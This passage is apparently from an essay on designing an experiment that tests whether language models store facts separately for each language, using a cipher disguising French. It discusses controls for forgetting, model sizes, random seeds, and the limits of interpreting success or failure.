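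The model must also keep its old knowledge in English. Otherwise a low cipher score might only show that training had damaged the facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) divides facts into known ones that appear in the training data, unknown ones that the model is learning, and known ones held back for testing. The second stage of the cipher experiment also needs a group like the third, to detect damage to old knowledge. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025) taught Igbo to a 7-billion-parameter model and found that freezing more weights generally preserved its original skills but hurt its Igbo, with a sharp drop on exam questions once more than 37.5% were frozen. The cipher design freezes about 75%, so it needs the passage questions to distinguish a poor grasp of the language from missing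 facts.

Finally, the experiment should use at least three model sizes, perhaps 1, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and several training runs of each. Oji and colleagues found limited transfer in a model with 572 million parameters, but larger models may transfer more. Repeated runs matter because Zhou found that models trained identically except for the random seed differed by more than the margin he had set in advance for calling two models equivalent.

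### What the design cannot settle

A failure on old facts would not distinguish separate stores for each language from one store that the model can look up only by the original name, and neither do the invented-fact experiments. Giving Curie's English name in the prompt would help if the name were the obstacle, but it might also let the model use a separate English store.

The test for a dominant language could miss a model that silently translates into middle-layer concepts near English words, because switching off English-specific neurons may leave those concepts intact. Teaching the cipher partly through English sentence pairs might also encourage such translation. In experiments by Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, when Gemma 4 was given enciphered sentences with Japanese translations, it misclassified 74% of the languages without verb-final order as verb-final, like Japanese. Without translations,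 it misclassified 15%.

A failure on new facts may have nothing to do with language. Park found that fine-tuning can leave new cities outside a network's existing map, even in a network that handled only coordinates. A researcher would have to test the new facts in several kinds of English question before attributing the failure to the language barrier.

The hardest problem is interpreting a success. A model that answers questions about Curie in disguised French may have connected the cipher to facts it learned from French text, which would not show that English and French share a store. The researcher could test only facts that the model knows in English but not in French, but those facts have already failed to transfer, so this would bias the result against the hypothesis. Avoiding this bias would require training a model from scratch and controlling which language each fact appears in,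 as Gaber and colleagues did.
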